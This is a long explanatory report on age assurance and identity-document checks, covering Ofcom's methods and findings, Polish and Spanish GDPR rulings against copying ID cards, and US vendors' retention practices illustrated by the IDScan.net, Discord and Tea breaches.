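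Headline scores can hide differences between groups. One NIST ranking averages 26 separate results, for two sexes at 13 ages, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Software with a good average may therefore still do badly on 16-year-old girls. NIST also compares results by region, and in September 2025 Regula's software had the lowest error for faces from Europe, East Africa, and East and South Asia, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*. A platform with an age limit of 16 needs the error rate for 15-year-olds from the places where its users live, rather than an overall average.

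Facial age estimation needs no document, but it requires a selfie or a short video, usually with a liveness check. Because the software doesn't try to identify anyone, the GDPR's special rule on biometric data arguably doesn't apply. But a vendor that keeps the selfie could later turn it into a biometric template, and the rule would then apply. Running the software on the user's phone avoids sending the picture but carries the same risk of tampering as in a document check. A 22-year-old who fails the estimate may have to photograph a passport and take a second selfie, which gives the site more data than if it had asked for the passport at the start.

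### Inferring age from behaviour

Four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's study rely first on age inference. Users state an age when they sign up, and the company's own models then use activity, behaviour and account details to estimate whether each user is a child. Users don't have to do anything more, and the companies told Ofcom they chose this approach partly for privacy.

But the models have to analyse everybody's behaviour repeatedly. A passport check can finish in a minute, while an inference system gives the company a reason to keep watching people and to hold on to old activity records. People may also not expect data from their chatting or video watching to be used for this purpose.

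Ofcom doesn't publish error rates for these models by age or group, but it did compare the number of users to whom each service applied child protections with Ofcom's estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than the estimates. Part of the gap may arise because the estimates include people who aren't logged in, but Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. The method is also slow, because a child has to use the service for a while before the model has anything to analyse.

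Some inferences need very little data. One service in the study treated an account created before 2012 as a sign that its owner was an adult, which required only a date the company already had.

### Bank, card, phone and email records

Other substitutes rely on a company that already knows something about the user. A bank check uses the age the user's bank has on record (Stanciuc, *UK social media ban*, 2026). Having a credit card suggests that the user is an adult, because British lenders don't issue credit cards to children. A mobile network can confirm whether it has lifted the adult-content filter on the user's phone number, and email-based methods estimate age from where else the user has used their email address.

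These methods create less new data than a passport scan, but they can link a visit to a bank account, phone number or email address, any of which may identify the visitor. In Ofcom's survey of people who watch pornography online, eight in ten were uncomfortable using a credit card to prove their age. Ofcom's data show how many users pass using each method, but not how often the methods are wrong.

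| Method | Data it takes | Main source of error | Accepted for a limit of 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | Selfie or video | Misses by a few years | Yes, with a second check near the limit |
| Behavioural inference | Continuing analysis of activity | Undetected children | Only to find children who got past another check |
| Bank record | Age held by the bank | Somebody else's account | Yes |
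| Credit card | Card details | A parent's card | No |
| Mobile network | Phone number | A parent's contract or an old filter setting | No |
| Email | Address and where its owner has used it | A shared or new address | No |

The last column matters because the UK ban is due to start in spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) examines which methods would work for it. Stanciuc writes that card, phone and email checks are ruled out because they only show that somebody is 18. The four remaining methods, photo identification, bank records, digital identity services and face estimation, all depend on a photo document at some stage. About 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence, so many of them would probably have to get one. For this age limit, the substitutes mostly move the document check to another company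 or keep it as a fallback.

### The regulators' reply

Child-safety regulators answer that a service can't protect children if it doesn't know which users are children, and that asking visitors to type in an age doesn't work. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), which the regulator updated in September 2026, sets four criteria for a "highly effective" check at 18:

- technical accuracy, which is how well the method works in the laboratory
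- robustness, which is how well it works in real conditions
- reliability, meaning that the result is reproducible and rests on trustworthy evidence
- fairness, meaning that the method avoids or minimises bias

Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet this standard: photo identification, digital identity services, and the five substitutes in the table other than behavioural inference. It rejects self-declared ages, debit cards, and terms of service that merely forbid children to use a site. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

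Ofcom accepts that a name is usually irrelevant, and it isn't defending passport scans as such. It disagrees with EFF about whether to check users at all. It also insists that companies obey data protection law when they carry out checks, and that they do not treat privacy and safety as a trade-off. This system can address part of EFF's complaint, because a social media service may check only the users who want to see adult content. Five of the services Ofcom studied do this, and only a small proportion of their users have completed a check.

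The standard can still rule out methods that collect little data. Burt (2026) reports in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar* that Ofcom is investigating whether the device-level checks used by Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, are good enough. These checks determine the user's age on the phone or computer, so that each website doesn't have to ask again.

### Fraud and impersonation

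People who work on fraud have a different reply, which is that the purpose of a check is often to establish who someone is. A lender needs to know who is borrowing the money, and an estimate that the applicant is about 34 doesn't help. A service has the same need when someone has lost a password and wants to recover an account. EFF's argument is about access to lawful speech, so it doesn't really conflict with this.

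Impersonation is also a problem in age checks, because a child can hold an adult's photograph up to the camera. Two of the four dating services in Ofcom's study had no liveness check, although the services have since begun to improve their systems. Asking for a document wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since a child can just as easily photograph a parent's passport. The risk is a much better reason to test for a live face than to collect a name and a document number.

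### Whether the checks protect children

The best evidence that age checks work comes from pornography sites. Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many visits ended at the age check. Five children had also visited pornography sites in an earlier round of tracking. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight after it introduced checks, but the sample is tiny, and Pornhub also stopped accepting new British users in February 2026.

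The other half of the children reached sites that showed pornography without a check. One 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in the earlier round later visited 25 sites. Adults also seem to have moved to sites without checks. Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced checks, while 10 of 17 sites without them gained visitors. One of those grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. A mandate can therefore send people to the sites least likely to protect their privacy or obey the law.

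There is little sign of a benefit on social media so far. In spring 2025, before the new duties began, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, and late that year 73% did. These surveys depend on memory, and their results also reflect how well platforms moderate content and what their recommendation systems show to children. The share of 15- to 17-year-olds who visited at least one of the three largest dating apps was 12% in both May and December 2025, although the samples were small and the apps have since tightened their checks.

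In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom tells services that rely on behavioural inference to switch to an accepted method or prove that theirs works. That is reasonable if poor checks explain the results. But if children see harmful content mainly because platforms recommend it, better checks will help only where the platform also changes what it shows to the children it identifies. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, expects "motivated children" to try to get round the under-16 ban, and the regulator plans to publish research on their methods within a year of the ban taking effect.

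## When is a copy of the document necessary? Rulings in Europe

Organisations usually copy identity documents for a reason, such as preventing fraud, filling in a guest register or complying with anti-money-laundering law. Since 2025, regulators and courts in Poland and Spain have tested several of these reasons against the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on necessity in two cases about other kinds of data. Most of the organisations lost, typically because they could have achieved a legitimate aim without a copy.

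### Banks and a delivery app in Poland

ING Bank Śląski, Poland's fourth-largest bank, did not copy identity documents before Poland amended its anti-money-laundering law in July 2018. It then rewrote its procedures. From 1 April 2019 to 23 September 2020, staff scanned the identity cards of customers and potential customers in every situation the procedures listed, and in many of them the bank would not serve the customer without a scan. It even scanned cards when people complained about a cash machine, according to *The bank cannot scan customers’ identity cards without appropriate purpose analysis* (2025), a statement from UODO, Poland's data protection authority.

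Notes from Poland's *Poland fines ING Bank Śląski 18.4m zloty over data privacy violations* (2025) reports that the bank said it was following anti-money-laundering rules. Those rules let banks copy documents, but UODO interprets this permission narrowly. A bank must first assess the risk that the particular customer and activity present, and may demand a copy only if it can show that it needs one to counter that risk. ING had not made this assessment. On 23 July 2025 UODO fined it 18,416,400 zloty, or €4,375,273 according to EDPB's *Polish SA* (2025), for breaching the rules on lawfulness, purpose limitation and minimisation.

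UODO stressed the scale of the scanning, since the bank had 4.72 million customers, and the risk of identity theft and loan fraud. It did not find that any customer had been harmed. A Polish identity card shows the holder's face, date of birth, parents' names and national identification number (PESEL).

Banks had a less intrusive option than copying identity cards. According to Privacy World (2019), UODO pointed out that many banks first check a customer's PESEL number against the population register, which they have a legal right to consult. In March 2020 the head of UODO, Nowak (2020), complained to the financial supervisor that many institutions copied identity cards at almost every transaction. ING was scanning cards on both dates, so it had some warning. When a customer complains about a cash machine, even checking the register seems unnecessary, because the bank can find the withdrawal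 from the card number and the time.

The Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw has since upheld the fine (Telepolis.pl, *ING skanował dowody. Sąd podtrzymał karę*, November 2026). Chałas (2026), in *Kiedy bank może skopiować dowód osobisty?*, treats the case as a guide to the limits of anti-money-laundering procedures.

Polish banks can fairly complain that two authorities are giving them different guidance. Rzeczpospolita's *Wszystko jasne. Bank może zażądać skanu dowodu. RPO dostał odpowiedź* (2026) reports that Poland's inspector of financial information has confirmed that banks may ask customers to email a scan of their identity card. The inspector added that the law does not prescribe this method and that a bank should first ask for a qualified electronic signature, which verifies the signer's identity without a picture of the card. Iga Małobęcka-Szwast, a lawyer at the University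 of Warsaw, told the newspaper that banks often demand copies mechanically, probably because a copy is the easiest way to prove to a supervisor that they did their checks.

The University of Wrocław's *New publication by Dominika Kuźnicka-Błaszkowska* reports that an academic article on the ING decision calls for privacy and financial supervisors to coordinate, so that banks don't face contradictory demands. That is reasonable when a customer is opening an account and both supervisors' rules apply. It doesn't justify the cash-machine scans, which anti-money-laundering law did not require.

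In March 2026 UODO was stricter with a company that has no anti-money-laundering duties. Restaurant Partner Polska, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Poland, asked for a scan or photo of a document when it suspected fraud, for example because a courier had reported counterfeit money or an attempted theft, or because the payment card did not match the user's details. The company argued that such requests were exceptional and that it had assessed their effect on privacy beforehand, but UODO fined it 5,898,064 zloty and ordered it to stop and to delete the scans within 30 days. According to UODO's *Documents cannot be copied without a legal basis* (2026), only bodies that a law expressly authorises may copy identity documents, and only in exceptional cases.

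ING could lawfully have copied some cards if it had assessed the risk first, but in UODO's view no assessment could have made Glovo's copying lawful. That view is debatable, because the GDPR allows a business to process data for a legitimate interest without a specific law if the processing is necessary, and UODO named no other way in its statement for Glovo to identify somebody who pays with forged notes. But Glovo could perhaps have closed the account, refused cash from that user or gone to the police, none of which would have required a picture of an identity card.

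Polish courts have also rejected the possibility of a future legal claim as a reason for keeping data. In January 2025 the Supreme Administrative Court sided with UODO against Bank Millennium, ruling that possible claims do not justify keeping a former customer's data once the contract has ended. The case was not specifically about document images, but businesses often give the same reason for keeping those.

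### Hotels in Spain

Spanish hotels must record their guests' details and report them to the authorities under Royal Decree 933/2021. Many scanned or photocopied each guest's identity card at check-in. According to the law firm Garrigues, they argued that they needed copies to comply with the decree and that copying made registration much faster.

The Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, has fined hotels for copying guests' identity documents or demanding copies. One hotel in Mallorca scanned a Dutch guest's passport, including the photograph, and kept the scan on its computer system. Noudiari reports that the hotel also used the photograph to stop people from charging things to somebody else's hotel card. Augusta Abogados' *Se puede recoger las fotocopias de DNI a clientes* (2025) describes a fine for a hotel in Cantabria that had demanded a photocopy when it only needed to verify certain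 details. Hosteltur's *Registro de viajeros* describes another case, in which a hotel cancelled the booking of a guest who refused to provide a copy, and the agency again found that the hotel had asked for too much.

The agency turned these decisions into general advice on 17 June 2025. The AEPD's *Nota de la Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* gives two reasons why hotels should not ask for a copy of an identity card or passport.

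A copy of a Spanish identity card includes a photograph, an expiry date, the parents' names and an access number for the chip, none of which the decree requires. If the copy leaks, someone could use it to impersonate the guest. The hotel also still has to ask for details that the card doesn't show, such as a telephone number and an email address.

The second reason is that a copy sent by email doesn't establish that the sender is the person on the card, so it doesn't serve the decree's purpose of protecting people and property from criminals who use hotels. This objection would apply even if the copy contained only the necessary data.

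Instead, the agency suggests that guests fill in a form that asks only for the required details. At the desk, a receptionist can check the form against the card and hand the card back. Online, the hotel could use a digital certificate, compare the guest's details with those attached to the payment method, or send a code to the guest's phone or email address. The agency allows other methods, but each hotel must assess them itself.

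The advice for the front desk is convincing, but some of the online options are weak. A code sent to a phone shows that the guest has the phone whose number they typed in. It doesn't show that the name is real, so if a copy is unsuitable because it can't establish identity with certainty, the code is unsuitable too. The better argument for the code is that the hotel doesn't end up with a passport copy that somebody could steal.

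Hotels have found the decree confusing. Their national federation, CEHAT (2025), complained that Spain had not yet adopted detailed rules for it and that even police forces were unsure how to apply it. But the federation accepted that photocopying guests' documents was illegal. Its European counterpart called for a national technological solution.

### Parcels, energy certificates and a disputed fine

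A customer's consent does not make an unnecessary copy lawful. Orange España, a telecoms company, required photocopies of customers' identity cards when it delivered parcels, and argued that the customers had expressly consented. The AEPD still found a breach of minimisation, as Augusta Abogados explains. Consent can provide a legal basis for processing data, but the business must still limit the data to what it needs.

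Small businesses have to follow the rule too. In March 2026 the Spanish agency fined the issuer of an energy performance certificate, which rates a building's energy use, €1,000 for asking a client for a full copy of the front of their identity card. The issuer wanted the copy in order to authorise a person, and the agency found that it included data not needed for that purpose. A signed form with a name and card number would presumably have been enough. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists the case under the Spanish agency, but its summary mistakenly calls the regulator Italian.

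Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, reprimanded the provincial council of Pontevedra for filing a copy of a citizen's identity card, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD reprimands Pontevedra for filing a copy of the DNI* (April 2026). The citizen had gone to the council to contest a fine, and the council demanded the copy, saying it needed to verify who was objecting. The agency replied that an official could have looked at the card and recorded having done so. The council deleted the copy and changed its procedure. According to *Cyber Monday Flash*, a newsletter from the law firm ECIJA, the agency's position is that a public body's need to verify an identity does not in itself justify keeping the document.

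The Pontevedra decision weakens the argument that only a copy can prove that somebody checked a document, since the agency accepted an official's note as proof. But that case involved contesting a fine, and few people would impersonate someone else to do that. A lender faces people with a strong motive to lie, so a clerk's note may not be enough for a loan application.

### When a request counts as processing

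A dispute at a prison in Lanzarote allowed Spain's Supreme Court to decide when the minimisation rule begins to apply. In 2019 an official there missed three days of work and handed in a medical certificate that said "indisposed". Managers asked for the diagnosis and treatment. He refused, and they disciplined him.

The AEPD penalised the prison service for requesting the information, since the certificate was enough to monitor absences. Spain's National Appellate Court annulled the penalty, reasoning that no processing had taken place because the official had never handed over the information. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 26 March 2026. Blanco and Enebral (2026) explain in *The Supreme Court defines the scope of ‘processing’* that an organisation must now comply with the GDPR's principles from the moment it asks for data, even if it never receives them. Their law firm, Garrigues,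 represented the AEPD.

On the Supreme Court's reasoning, a website whose form says "upload your passport" begins processing when the form asks for the passport. The business therefore has to justify asking for all of it, even if its software reads only the date of birth in memory and discards the picture two seconds later. This applies even to visitors who close the page without uploading anything.

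The judgment doesn't prohibit such forms. A business that has good reason to test for forgery can argue that it needs to see the whole document, but it has to work out that argument before it publishes the form. If it only reads the date, it has little reason to ask for an uncovered page, even if it deletes the image quickly.

The ruling binds only Spanish courts, and it concerned a public employer. The Supreme Court relied partly on a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, case C-175/20, which held that a public authority begins collecting data when it requests them. Blanco and Enebral believe the rule also covers private businesses. They are probably right, since the GDPR's definition of processing does not distinguish between public and private bodies.

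An earlier complaint shows how the ruling could change a case. A man who went to a Madrid transport office about a fault with an anonymous travel card said that the clerk took and scanned his identity card before hearing what the problem was. The transport authority acknowledged that the fault did not call for a scan, but it didn't know whether the clerk had completed one, and its software for anonymous cards couldn't store documents. AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* on the transport authority closed the case for lack of evidence. If asking for the card already counts as processing, it matters much less whether the scan was completed, although somebody would still have to prove that the clerk asked for the card.

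### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice has the final say on what the GDPR means. Its most useful recent judgment on necessity is *Mousse*, case C-394/23, decided on 9 January 2025. The French rail company SNCF Connect required online ticket buyers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so it could address them in the usual way. Mousse, an association that campaigns against discrimination, objected.

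The Court found that the company could greet its customers in neutral words. According to *Signposts From Luxembourg* (Finlay, 2026), a customer's title was not "objectively indispensable", so it was not necessary for the transport contract or, in the circumstances, for the company's legitimate interest. A title is a choice between two words, and it is far less useful to a thief than a passport. Since a railway can't insist on a title merely because asking for one is customary, a hotel can hardly insist on a copy of a passport merely to speed up check-in.

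*Mousse* is less relevant to banks. The railway relied on its contract and its own interests, whereas a bank that carries out customer due diligence relies on a legal duty, so what is necessary depends on what that duty requires.

*Comdribus* (case C-371/24), decided on 19 March 2026, concerns a man whom police in Paris detained in May 2020 for organising a demonstration without prior notice and for disobedience. He refused to let them take his fingerprints and photograph for a police database of suspects. French courts acquitted him of the offence that had prompted the request, but fined him €300 for refusing.

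According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data solely* (2026), reasonable suspicion of an offence is not enough to justify taking biometric data. The police must be able to assess each case and must give a clear reason, which can be brief. A national law that makes collection systematic breaches EU law. The state may punish a refusal only if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate. The Paris Court of Appeal has to apply these rules to the €300 fine in the case.

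The police judgment interprets Directive 2016/680, which covers criminal investigations, so it does not directly govern document checks in shops, hotels or banks, which come under the GDPR. The directive's test for biometric data, "strictly necessary", is also stricter than the GDPR's ordinary minimisation rule. UODO accepted that ING's plain scans fell outside Article 9, the GDPR's stricter rule for biometric and other sensitive data. The judgment could be more relevant when a bank searches its files for repeated faces, because the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation also uses "strictly necessary" for sensitive data.

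Even so, *Comdribus* and the ING decision both reject automatic collection from everybody. Software, however, asks every user for the same information unless someone programs it to do otherwise. A bank could set it to request a copy only for certain transactions or levels of risk, but UODO wants the bank to assess the individual customer, which may require other data about them. None of these rulings settles how detailed that assessment has to be.

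### Opening an account, checking in and requesting data

The rulings apply different laws, but an organisation could use them to draw up the same short set of questions before it asks anybody for a copy:

1. What does it need to establish in this particular transaction?
2. Would a copy of the document establish it?
3. Could it get a sufficiently reliable answer with less data?
4. If a law is the reason for the copy, does that law actually require or allow one?

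Anti-money-laundering law requires a person who opens a bank account to prove who they are. A copy of a passport helps to establish this, particularly if the bank also checks that the document is genuine and belongs to the applicant. It is harder to decide whether the copy is necessary. If the customer has a suitable electronic identity or a qualified signature, the bank can often do without a copy. Polish law allows a copy if the customer has neither. From July 2027, EU law will require banks to keep copies of the documents they obtain for due diligence.

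Małobęcka-Szwast told Rzeczpospolita that Polish banks may demand copies only in situations that trigger due diligence, such as a new business relationship, a withdrawal of more than €15,000 or a transfer of more than €1,000. Reporting a broken cash machine is not one of these situations. A bank that already has a valid copy on file will also struggle to justify asking for another for a routine transfer.

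At a staffed hotel in Spain, the receptionist needs the details on the official list and some assurance that they are correct. The receptionist can get both by looking at the card, so a copy is unnecessary. A holiday flat with a key box is more difficult because nobody is there to look at the card. A digital credential that reveals only the required details would work well there, and Garrigues suggests that hotels explore the EU's digital identity framework. Until guests have such credentials, the owner has to choose among the agency's weaker online options or ask guests to show their cards on a video call. Hotels in other countries may be under different guest-registration laws, so they can't simply adopt the Spanish answer.

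In the third case, someone uses their right under the GDPR to ask a company for all the data it holds about them. The company needs to know that the request comes from the right person, because sending a customer's order history to a stranger would be a breach. Article 12(6) lets it ask for additional information to confirm the person's identity if it has reasonable doubts.

A copy of a passport is often poor evidence that a data protection request comes from the customer. An online shop may know its customer only by an email address and a delivery address, neither of which is on a passport, and have no photograph to compare with the one in the document. A thief could also buy a stolen passport image and send it to the shop. Asking the customer to log in, or to reply to a message sent to the address on file, makes more sense and requires almost no new data. Garrigues notes that the Spanish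 agency has fined businesses that generally demanded a photocopy from people exercising their data protection rights.

A clinic that receives a letter from an unfamiliar address asking for a full medical history has more reason to be careful. It could ask the patient to come in and show an identity card. If the patient can't travel, a masked copy showing only the name, date of birth and document number might be justified, provided the clinic already holds those details to compare it with. The clinic should delete the copy after the comparison.

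### Reading a card without keeping an image

Most of these organisations kept a recognisable copy. Regulators have said much less about software that scans a document, extracts a few fields and deletes the image. The decision closest to this case is the AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* on a hotel run by the Spanish company Wellness Sport CIO.

A guest complained in March 2024 that a hotel's reception had scanned his identity card when staff could have noted down the details. The hotel replied that it never scanned or photocopied documents, but it also described using a desktop reader that scans them. The receptionist puts the card in the reader, which extracts the text by optical character recognition and sends it to the hotel's booking software. In a video the hotel supplied, the receptionist placed only the back of the card in the reader. The software filled in nine fields,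 including the card number, name, date of birth and address, and the receptionist typed in others, such as the guest's sex and telephone number.

The agency closed the case without finding an infringement. It reasoned that the royal decree doesn't say how a hotel must collect the data, so a hotel may use a machine if it respects data minimisation. The reader worked locally and nobody could reach it from the internet. In the agency's view, the system kept only what was necessary.

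This supports the view that software may read a document and keep only the needed fields, but less strongly than it appears to, because the investigators could not establish whether the system saved a complete image of the side it scanned. The product's technical documents suggested that it could save one, since they listed automatic cropping of the signature, the photograph and the document image among its functions. The agency still concluded that the system kept no more data than necessary.

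One of the nine fields was the card's issue date, which is not among the traveller details the decree lists. According to the booking software's manual, staff should enter the current date if they don't have the real one, so the field is hard to describe as necessary.

The agency also didn't discuss what data the reader captured incidentally. It gives the parents' names, which appear on the back of a Spanish identity card, as an example of excessive data when a hotel photocopies the card. Treating the reader differently makes sense if the main danger is that somebody could steal a stored picture, but less sense if the danger begins when the organisation asks for the data, as the Supreme Court's reasoning implies.

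Brief automatic reading probably still counts as processing that the organisation must justify, though it is likely to be easier to justify than a stored copy. In 2023 the Court of Justice held in case C-659/22 that a Czech app processed personal data when it was used to verify Covid certificates, which supports this view. Neither that judgment nor the hotel decision settles whether a business may capture a whole card to use one field.

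A local reader at a hotel desk is the easiest kind of check to defend. The agency didn't consider remote checks, in which the image goes to a vendor's server. A vendor that cited the decision would have to show that it deletes the image. The hotel didn't face a stricter test, though an inspector could have tested its reader with a dummy card.

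## Are scans deleted? Vendor settings, breaches and US law

An inspector can test the card reader on a hotel's desk, but when a scan goes to a vendor's server, the customer has to trust the vendor to delete it, and often doesn't know which vendor has it. In the United States, much of the public evidence about what vendors keep comes from data thefts. The most detailed case is the 2026 theft of driving licence scans from IDScan.net, a New Orleans vendor whose scanners make six images of a card.

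### The theft from IDScan.net

On 31 August 2026 a new user of the Russian cybercrime forum Exploit advertised Nexus, a service selling scans of North American identity documents. The seller offered the reporter Brian Krebs's licence as a free sample. Krebs (2026) reported the next day that Nexus claimed to hold more than 153 million driving licences, 10 million identity cards, three million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards.

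The seller said only that the scans came from "a major identity verification company", so Krebs used the timestamps to work out which one. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look them up and found scans for nine, all of whom had been travelling on or close to the dates of their scans. Krebs's own scan was from a day in June 2025 when he had shown his passport at the airport and, as far as he remembered, had handed his licence only to the Hertz car-hire desk. His mother had handed hers over at the same time, and their scans were timestamped seconds apart. The security researcher Zach Edwards had not hired a car, but a cannabis shop in Las Vegas had scanned his licence in August 2026. IDScan.net listed Hertz as a customer and had announced an exclusive agreement with the cannabis chain.

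The FBI opened an investigation on 1 September, and Nexus soon went offline. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that IDScan.net posted a notice on its website on 4 September, but included an instruction to search engines not to list the page. The updated *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) states that an intruder had access to part of the company's cloud from 4 April to 2 September 2026, and that the incident affected only VeriScan, its ID-scanning product. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a filing with the Illinois attorney general gives the starting date as 1 April. The company told Illinois that it had since restricted or shut down some of the interfaces that connect other software to its systems, which may be a clue to how the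 thief got in.

The notice also states that IDScan.net knows of no misuse of the data, although someone had been offering the scans for sale. Experts told Krebs that the infrared and ultraviolet images, which IDScan.net's customers took to catch forgeries, could help forgers make licences that pass automated checks.

### How many people the theft affected

The seller, Nexus, claimed more than 153 million licences, about ten times IDScan.net's preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million affected people in its Illinois filing of 17 September. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports a filing that lists 13 million.

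The seller counted records, while the company counted people. A nightclub regular might have dozens of records. But for both figures to be right, people would need to average ten to twelve records each, which seems high when the customers include people hiring a car on holiday.

Krebs checked the seller's claim by running a blank search on Nexus, which returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each. That is around 172 million records, close to the seller's total for all document types. This supports the seller's record count but doesn't show how many people the records belong to.

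Krebs's search for people he knew suggests that IDScan.net's estimate is too low. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers. If the theft affected 15 million of them, one driver in 16 would be on Nexus, and Krebs could have expected to find about one of the people he looked up, but he found nine. They were not a random sample, since several had hired cars from Hertz. But IDScan.net has not explained how it reached its estimate, and has acknowledged that it hasn't seen the whole stolen collection because "full access to the information required payment".

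### Scans from before the break-in

If the intruder first got in on 4 April 2026, Krebs's scan had been on the server for nine or ten months by then, and he had presumably returned the car long before. The thief could copy the scan only because the car-hire company or IDScan.net had kept it.

The seller claimed to have been copying new data continuously for more than a year. If that is true, the thief may have taken Krebs's scan within weeks of the rental, or even on the same day, and deleting it after 90 days might not have helped.

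The number of licences on Nexus rose by nearly 400,000 in one day while Krebs was watching. At that rate the seller would need about 383 days to collect 153 million, which fits the claim of more than a year. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* gives the seller's own figure as about 500,000 new documents a day. But a thief who found a large store of old scans could have copied them much faster at first, so the daily rate doesn't settle the question.

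IDScan.net's normal volume of business is a better check. The company advertises more than 21 million verifications a month, so it would have made roughly 105 million during the five months it says the intrusion lasted. If Nexus had 153 million licences and the company's dates are right, at least 48 million scans must already have been in storage when the intruder arrived. Otherwise, the seller exaggerated or the intrusion lasted longer than the company has found.

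By the same arithmetic, if every business using IDScan.net had deleted its scans after 30 days, the intruder would have found at most about 21 million scans on 4 April. The intruder could then have copied up to 105 million more as they came in. Deletion would have protected Krebs's licence but not Edwards's.

### Keeping everything by default

IDScan.net told VeriScan customers that it would keep scans by default, so it can't be accused of breaking a general promise to delete them. According to its help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*, new accounts collect every field and keep all records in IDScan.net's cloud unless the customer changes the settings. The page describes demographic data from the scans as "valuable to analyze for retail and marketing purposes". An older page, *Collect All Customer Information/Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Indefinitely*,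 gives the same default for earlier versions of the software.

Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, reported that businesses on the cheapest plan could not change the retention setting. On 2 December he cited company documentation that offered retention limits only on the three more expensive plans. A separate table in *ID scanning & age verification* shows custom retention on only two plans. But the help page now lists automatic deletion on every plan, including Basic. The company may have changed the plan or corrected the page, and it did not answer Krebs's questions.

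Even if the help page is right, customers on the Basic plan can only collect everything or nothing. A bar that wants to record visitors' ages without their names has to pay for a better plan.

Where automatic deletion is available, a business can choose a retention period between eight hours and one year. Any option except one year would have deleted Krebs's scan before 4 April. According to the page, the settings do not save automatically, so a manager who selects 30 days and forgets to press "Save" will keep every scan.

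Caesars Entertainment told Krebs it had not used VeriScan since February 2025 and had not authorised IDScan.net to retain data from its accounts. IDScan.net told Caesars that the incident should not affect it, but a former customer has few ways to confirm that.

### What other vendors keep

Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst at The Industry Group, which tracks companies that sell ID-scanning products, told Krebs that the theft resulted from an industry habit rather than one badly run company. He blames the practice of archiving scans that businesses only need for a yes-or-no decision.

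A September 2026 analysis on his group's website covered the policies of 26 vendors whose products read or check identity documents at kiosks, counters and check-in desks in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Ten published nothing about how long they keep images. The analysis also found that options for passing data through without storing it, or for replacing it with tokens, were typically hard to find in the documentation or available only on more expensive plans.

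Any of the ten vendors that publish nothing may still delete every image within a minute, and any of the other 16 may not follow their own policies. But a vendor that publishes nothing is harder to hold to account. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, and a vendor with no published policy has made no public promise.

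Retention periods vary widely among the vendors that publish them. Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, and the security company Entrust both have long default retention periods for their identity checks. Blockpass (2025) sets a different period for each plan. Mitzel gives the periods for Veriff's self-service plans in *What are the data retention policies for Veriff's Self-Serve and Enterprise plans*.

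| Service | Published retention period |
|---|---|
| IDScan.net's VeriScan | No end date by default |
| Plaid | As long as the business remains a customer, by default |
| Entrust | Up to three years for photos and videos, up to 365 days for biometric data |
| Blockpass, enterprise plan | Two years |
| Veriff, standard self-service plan | Three months |
| Blockpass, pay-as-you-go plan | Four weeks |
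| Blockpass, free plan | One week |

The law doesn't explain all of these differences. A bank may need a long record, but Blockpass keeps data for one week or two years depending on the customer's plan, and the most expensive plan keeps it longest. IDScan.net, by contrast, charged extra for deletion. Keefner expects more vendors to start advertising that they keep nothing and charging for retention, which would give businesses a financial reason to delete data.

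Some vendors discourage short retention periods. SheerID, which checks whether people qualify for discounts, lets businesses delete uploaded documents after seven days. SheerID's *Data retention and privacy settings* advises against the shortest options because they can make it harder to help customers or stop people from abusing offers. These problems matter, but the possible loss from a fraudulent student discount is small compared with the harm a stolen identity document can cause.

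A business's retention setting may not cover everything the vendor does with the data. The vendor Veriff, for example, reserves the right to retain personal data for its own purposes unless the law prohibits it, so a business that sets a short retention period also needs to read the contract.

### Discord, Tea and IDMerit

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had obtained data from a company that handled its customer support. The data may have included photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. These users had sent their documents to appeal decisions about their age, so the images were in the support system, which an automatic deletion rule for ordinary age checks may not cover. The attackers claimed to have far more, which Discord disputed.

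Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they might date, promised in its privacy policy to delete verification photos after checking users' identities. In July 2025 strangers found about 72,000 of its users' images in an old storage system. Around 13,000 were selfies or photographs of identity documents submitted for verification. The company said it had originally kept the data to meet law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. The images belonged to people who had joined before February 2024, so some had been there for at least 17 months.

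The three thefts have different lessons for a business that wants to delete its scans. A business using IDScan.net had to change a default setting that kept everything. Discord needed a rule for images that arrived outside the normal check. Tea needed to follow its existing rule, including in a storage system it no longer used for new members.

A fourth case is much less certain. Early in 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that an unprotected database with about a billion personal records belonged to IDMerit, an identity-checking company, but IDMerit disputed the report. The report is therefore weak evidence about what IDMerit kept, although an unprotected database of that size would be serious whoever owned it.

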